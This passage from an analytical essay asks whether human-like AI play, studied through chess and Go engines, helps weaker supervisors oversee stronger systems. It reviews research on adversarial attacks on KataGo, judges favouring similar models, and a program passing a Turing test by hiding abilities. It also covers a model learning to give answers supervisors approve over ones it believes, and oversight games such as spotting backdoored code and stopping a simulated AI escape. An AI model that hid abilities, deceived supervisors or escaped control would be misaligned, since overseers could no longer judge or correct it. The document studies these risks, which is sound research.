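Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness. After the attacking program found it, a Go expert on the team learned the strategy from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. The attacking program also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman Go program, without having trained against it.

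In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding positions of this kind to its training. The original attacking program then won none of 50 games against an updated network running 32 simulations per move. After more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 simulations. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence further, along with two others. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won when the defending program ran 65,536 simulations per move.

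| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo's added training positions, as of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against improving attackers | 42% |
| A transformer instead of a convolutional network | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against the attacks that the programs had trained on, but not against new ones. More search helped in some cases. Another new attacker won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round defence at 512 simulations, but only 4% at 4,096. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original one. People find the variations about equally easy to handle, but the programs had to learn each one separately. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to correct a mistake they all share.

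This weakness rarely affects people who use KataGo to review ordinary games, because it appears mainly when an opponent tries to exploit it. It is also easy to explain to a novice, so even a failure unlike a human's can become predictable once somebody has found it. Before this one was found, users could not have inferred it from KataGo's strength or confidence.

Both studies attacked self-play engines, so they don't show whether an imitation model such as Human SL would fail in a more familiar way. The imitation model's collapse in the Hanabi challenge suggests that resembling people in ordinary positions doesn't guarantee familiar failures.

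## Would human-like behaviour help people oversee a stronger system?

Knowing where a system tends to fail tells a supervisor where to look, but the supervisor still has to recognise a bad action and stop it. This is hard when the system is better at the task, because some of its best actions will look wrong and some of its mistakes will look fine. The argument that human-like behaviour would help has three steps:

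1. The supervisor of a stronger system has to judge actions they couldn't have found themselves.
2. People can judge an action if they could carry on successfully from it.
3. People can carry on from actions that resemble their own, so a strong system that stays close to human play is easier to supervise.

Zhang and colleagues gave oversight by weaker people as a reason to build engines like Allie, but they didn't test it, since none of the players in their study supervised the engine.

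### Carrying on and judging

The first step is often true, but checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A club player who would never find a checkmate eight moves deep can usually confirm it once an engine shows the line. Moves are harder to check when their benefit comes much later or depends on many variations.

Hamade and colleagues come closest to stating the second step formally. They count an agent's actions as interpretable exactly when a weaker agent could take over and still do well. This definition suits chess because a good move may have no short explanation. But a player can follow up a move well without knowing whether it was right. Someone who wins easily after an engine captures a pawn may never notice that another move would have won the queen. A player may also willingly continue from a bad move because they have missed the opponent's best reply. The result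 might reveal that mistake, but a supervisor has to judge the move before the result is known.

The third step is the weakest. In team chess, Maia was a poor senior partner for another Maia, while an engine that allowed for its partner's mistakes did well without imitating people. Strong human play can also be hard to follow, as beginners found when they played Hanabi with experts. A system that plays like its supervisor is no stronger than the supervisor, and an amateur may find a system that plays like a grandmaster almost as hard to judge as Stockfish.

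### Shared blind spots

A supervisor is most useful for catching mistakes they wouldn't make themselves. Suppose a system chooses wrongly in 10% of cases, and its supervisor would also choose wrongly in 10%. If the supervisor catches every error except those they would have made too, the share that slips through depends on how much their errors overlap:

independent errors: 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

fully shared errors: 10%

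Halfway between these extremes, 5.5% slip through. The system and the supervisor are each as accurate in one case as in the others, but making their mistakes more alike can let up to ten times as many through. The attack on KataGo shows the advantage of making different mistakes. A person watching could have recognised the danger while KataGo's estimated chance of winning was still over 99%.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured this kind of overlap in image recognition. They asked 145 people to sort distorted pictures into 16 categories and say how confident they were. Five neural networks did the same task. A statistical model then combined the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each, and estimated how strongly their judgments were correlated, given the correct answer.

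This correlation was about 0.7 for two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks, but only about 0.4 for a person and a network. A network that imitated people perfectly would therefore lose much of its independence. A person paired with a network could outperform both a pair of people and a pair of networks, even when one member was less accurate than the other. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that AI advice should be "as independent as possible from human judgment", and contrast this with the goal of building models that mimic people.

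Their theory has an exception that matters for supervising much stronger systems. Let a_H and a_M be the abilities of the person and the machine to tell right answers from wrong ones, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The accuracy of the pair rises with

(a_H² + a_M² − 2ρ a_H a_M) / (1 − ρ²)

If both abilities are 1, raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.7 lowers this quantity from 1.43 to 1.18, so similarity hurts. If the machine's ability is 3 and the person's is 1, the same change raises it from 9.0 to 11.4. In this second case the person adds little knowledge, but the statistical model can use their answers to estimate and subtract the errors they share with the machine. A supervisor who only approves or rejects actions can't make this correction, so the second case gives little support to human-like behaviour.

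Independent errors don't solve the problem of a weak supervisor either. Steyvers and colleagues found that mixed pairs did best only when the person and the network were fairly close in accuracy. Under their theory, mixed pairs do best only within a limited accuracy gap, even if the errors are completely independent.

Shoresh and Loewenstein found a similar limit in chess teams where a manager chose between moves proposed by Maia and Leela. When the two engines were about equally strong, the best real manager scored 54%, but a nearly ideal one, which could simulate the rest of the game against the actual opponent, scored 80%. As Leela's advantage over Maia grew, the real managers eventually found no gains, while the nearly ideal one still found some even when Leela was much stronger. Partners who make different mistakes give a supervisor more chances to improve the result, but the supervisor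 has to know which partner is right.

### Judges that favour similar systems

A supervisor may also rate a system too highly because both make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this with language models as judges in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Nine models marked other models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The researchers measured how similar two models were by how often they gave the same answers, including the same wrong ones, beyond what their accuracy would predict.

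Goel and colleagues found that all nine judge models gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after accounting for the models' real accuracy (correlations between 0.35 and 0.65). One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version with known answers (51% against 41%).

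Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, strong models also learned more from weaker ones whose mistakes differed from their own. Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If this continues, a strong model may become a less independent check on another.

These results are correlations from multiple-choice tests, and all the judges were programs. They don't prove that people would overrate an engine that makes the same mistakes they do. But a person who believes a wrong answer has a reason to approve that answer when a system gives it, so human-like errors need more outside checking than people might expect from how familiar they look.

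### Hidden ability and misplaced trust

A system's human-like behaviour doesn't show what else it can do. The same Allie network can play at ratings from about 1000 to 2600, depending on the rating its operator enters, so a weak game by Allie is no evidence of a weak network. If an engine uses KL-regularised search, its operator can also make it play less like a person by lowering the penalty for departing from human-like moves. A supervisor who has watched only human-like play knows how the system behaves at its current setting but may know little about its limits.

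Tests that reward human-like behaviour can make this problem worse. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a Turing test discourages a computer from showing inhuman ability, such as doing long sums quickly and correctly. A program could therefore pass by hiding abilities that a supervisor needs to know about.

Familiar behaviour may also lead a supervisor to check less. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes automation bias, in which reviewers trust a system's output too much, stop keeping their own understanding of the task, and then fail to notice the system's errors. That report covers AI agents in general and doesn't compare human-like ones with others. But Dreyfuss and Raux found that people learned an AI's real pattern of failures less well when it had a name and typed its answers, which suggests that a human appearance can add to the problem.

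Organisations can make the same mistake. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by secretly working against the company. In making this argument, the company assumed that it would oversee AI systems at least as well as it oversees employees. The reviewers found this assumption unjustified, partly because overseers may be wrong about what an AI agent can access or do. Managers may be more willing to make this assumption about a system that behaves like a colleague, even though it can work much faster and in many copies at once.

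### Telling people from programs

Close imitation also makes it harder to tell whether a person or a program acted. Online chess sites face this problem because they forbid players to use engines during games. They check for play that would be surprising from a person of the player's strength, and more human-like engine moves are harder to detect this way.

*Derived metrics for the game of Go* notes that strong players can often recognise an engine's style, but that occasional help from one may be impossible to detect. In *Chess Signatures of Play*, Turk and Polson (2026) tested a new detection method on simulated games. It caught 98% of blatant cases and almost none of the subtle ones.

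This matters less when a supervisor is watching a program already labelled as one, and more when someone has to work out from old records whether a person or a program made each decision. Developers of human-like systems should therefore keep reliable records of what their systems did, because people may not be able to tell later from the behaviour alone.

### Training a strong model with a weak supervisor

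If a weak supervisor could train a strong system to do what the supervisor intends, the system might not need to stay close to human behaviour. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) tested this with language models from the GPT-4 family. One task was to find the first move in chess puzzles from Lichess.

They first trained a small model on correct solutions, then used its answers, including the wrong ones, to train a larger model. A copy of the larger model trained on correct solutions showed what it could do with perfect supervision. The researchers measured how much of the gap the weak supervisor's student recovered:

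(student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct solutions − supervisor)

For example, if the supervisor solves 30% of puzzles, its student 50%, and the properly trained student 80%, the share recovered is (50 − 30)/(80 − 30) = 40%.

The students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% of it when the two models were close in size. For any given supervisor, the share recovered fell as the student grew. Using models of intermediate size, each training the next, worked better than having the smallest model train the largest directly. These results support keeping the supervisor and the system close in ability, at least at each step, but they are not evidence for making the system play like a person.

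The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. In language tasks, Burns and colleagues reduced this by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when the supervisor disagreed. With the largest difference in size between supervisor and student, the median share of the performance gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues warn that future systems may imitate their supervisors better than these models did. Such a system might learn to give the answer a person would approve instead of the one it has most reason to believe, and a good model of human behaviour could make that easier.

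Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, improved on this kind of training by using only the supervisor's answers that were most likely to be right. They identified these answers by training a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal numbers, whether an answer was correct. The table shows how many chess puzzles the students solved. The supervisors themselves solved 6.9% (Qwen3) and 28.5% (OLMo2).

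| Student | Trained on random supervisor answers | Trained on selected answers | Trained on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 33.7% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | 37.0% | 41.2% | 52.9% |
| OLMo2, 13 billion | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

In Uzunoğlu and colleagues' experiments, selected supervisor answers worked at least as well as correct solutions for the Qwen3 students, but much worse for the OLMo2 students. About 95% of the answers selected from the Qwen3 supervisor were correct, and they came mostly from easier puzzles. Most of the benefit came from the choice of puzzles. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's answers to the same puzzles with the official solutions, the largest Qwen3 student still solved 43.6%.

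A weak supervisor can therefore be useful if someone knows when to trust it. But the selection network needed puzzles with known answers for training, and people won't have known answers when they supervise a system on problems nobody can solve. The network also became less reliable when the researchers moved it to a different kind of task.

### Oversight when the system resists

The models in these training experiments weren't trying to deceive anyone. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied games in which one language model has the role of defeating oversight and another has the role of stopping it. They gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role and compared these with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. They used the trends to estimate how often a supervisor would succeed against a system rated 400 points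 higher there.

| Game | What the supervisor must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful change hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's estimate is far higher than the rest partly because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The estimates already assume the best number of intermediate steps, in which each trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each have a 70% chance of success will both succeed only 49% of the time.

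In Debate and Wargames, greater general ability helped supervisors but helped their opponents little. In Backdoor Code, it helped attackers more than supervisors. Who benefits therefore depends heavily on the task and the information the supervisor receives. None of the games tested whether human-like behaviour helps oversight, but Mafia shows one danger, because the hidden enemy wins by behaving like everyone else.

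These are rough estimates. Engels and colleagues instructed the models to deceive, measured general ability by a popularity-based ranking, and included no human supervisors in their experiments. Stronger models have appeared since, so the trends may have changed.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a weak judge that scores a stronger model's answer after seeing a critic's argument. It cites earlier experiments in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invented problems. Such a critic can help a supervisor judge an answer the supervisor could not have written, without requiring the stronger model to imitate people.

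*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using oversight methods of this kind in production, and no research on how people could oversee very large amounts of AI output, such as the code and experiments produced by automated research. Even if human-like behaviour made each action easier to judge, a supervisor would not have time to judge so many.

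### The cost of staying close to people

A strong system is most useful when it finds good actions that people would miss, but a penalty for departing from human behaviour discourages those actions. Suppose people play a certain move 1% of the time, and it raises the winning chance from 0.50 to 0.60. With KL-regularised search at λ = 0.1, the engine plays the move only 2.7% of the time. The engine becomes easier to supervise largely because it rarely plays the moves that made supervision difficult.

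The skill-compatible engines also lost a lot of strength, with results in ordinary chess that put them about 315 to 920 Elo points below Leela. By contrast, tandem training barely reduced a language model's accuracy while making its reasoning easier for a weaker model to continue, so the loss in performance depends on the method and the task.

Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on what share of errors the supervisor catches. If a strong system errs in 2% of cases and its supervisor catches none of its errors, 2% of cases still end in error. A human-like system that errs in 10% of cases does better only if its supervisor catches more than 80% of its errors.

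A weaker supervisor can also make a strong system worse by overruling it. Suppose the system errs in 2% of cases, the supervisor would err in 10%, and their errors are independent. The system is then right in about 84% of the cases where only one of them is right. A supervisor who always uses their own choice raises the error rate from 2% to 10%.

These calculations treat all errors as equally serious. In a job where a single missed error could be disastrous, an operator might reasonably accept much weaker performance for a better chance of catching that error. But the operator would need evidence that people catch more of a human-like system's errors, and the research on shared mistakes gives reason to expect that they would catch fewer.

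### Where the argument survives

The argument for human-like behaviour is strongest when the supervisor may have to take over at any moment. A driver who takes over from a car's software needs to be left in a situation they can handle, whether or not they can judge the software's earlier decisions. But developers can train a system directly to leave people in such situations, as in team chess, and the resulting system need not behave like a person.

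Human-like behaviour is also a reasonable choice when ordinary human performance is good enough. The supervisor should then have help from a checker that makes different mistakes. For example, a chess teacher supervising a Maia sparring partner could use Stockfish to find blunders that both the teacher and Maia would overlook.

An imitation model might be more useful to a supervisor as a reference than as the system that chooses the moves. A strong engine could play freely while the imitation model flags moves that people would almost never choose, so the supervisor can ask for an explanation or a second opinion. This would keep the engine's strength and direct the supervisor's attention to its least familiar moves. It would miss errors that look human, so the supervisor would also need to check some ordinary-looking moves.

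Chess would be a good place to test these ideas with people. Researchers could plant equally serious errors in the play of a human-like engine and an ordinary one of the same strength, then ask players to approve or reject each move. They should count the good moves that players reject as well as the errors they catch, because a supervisor who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
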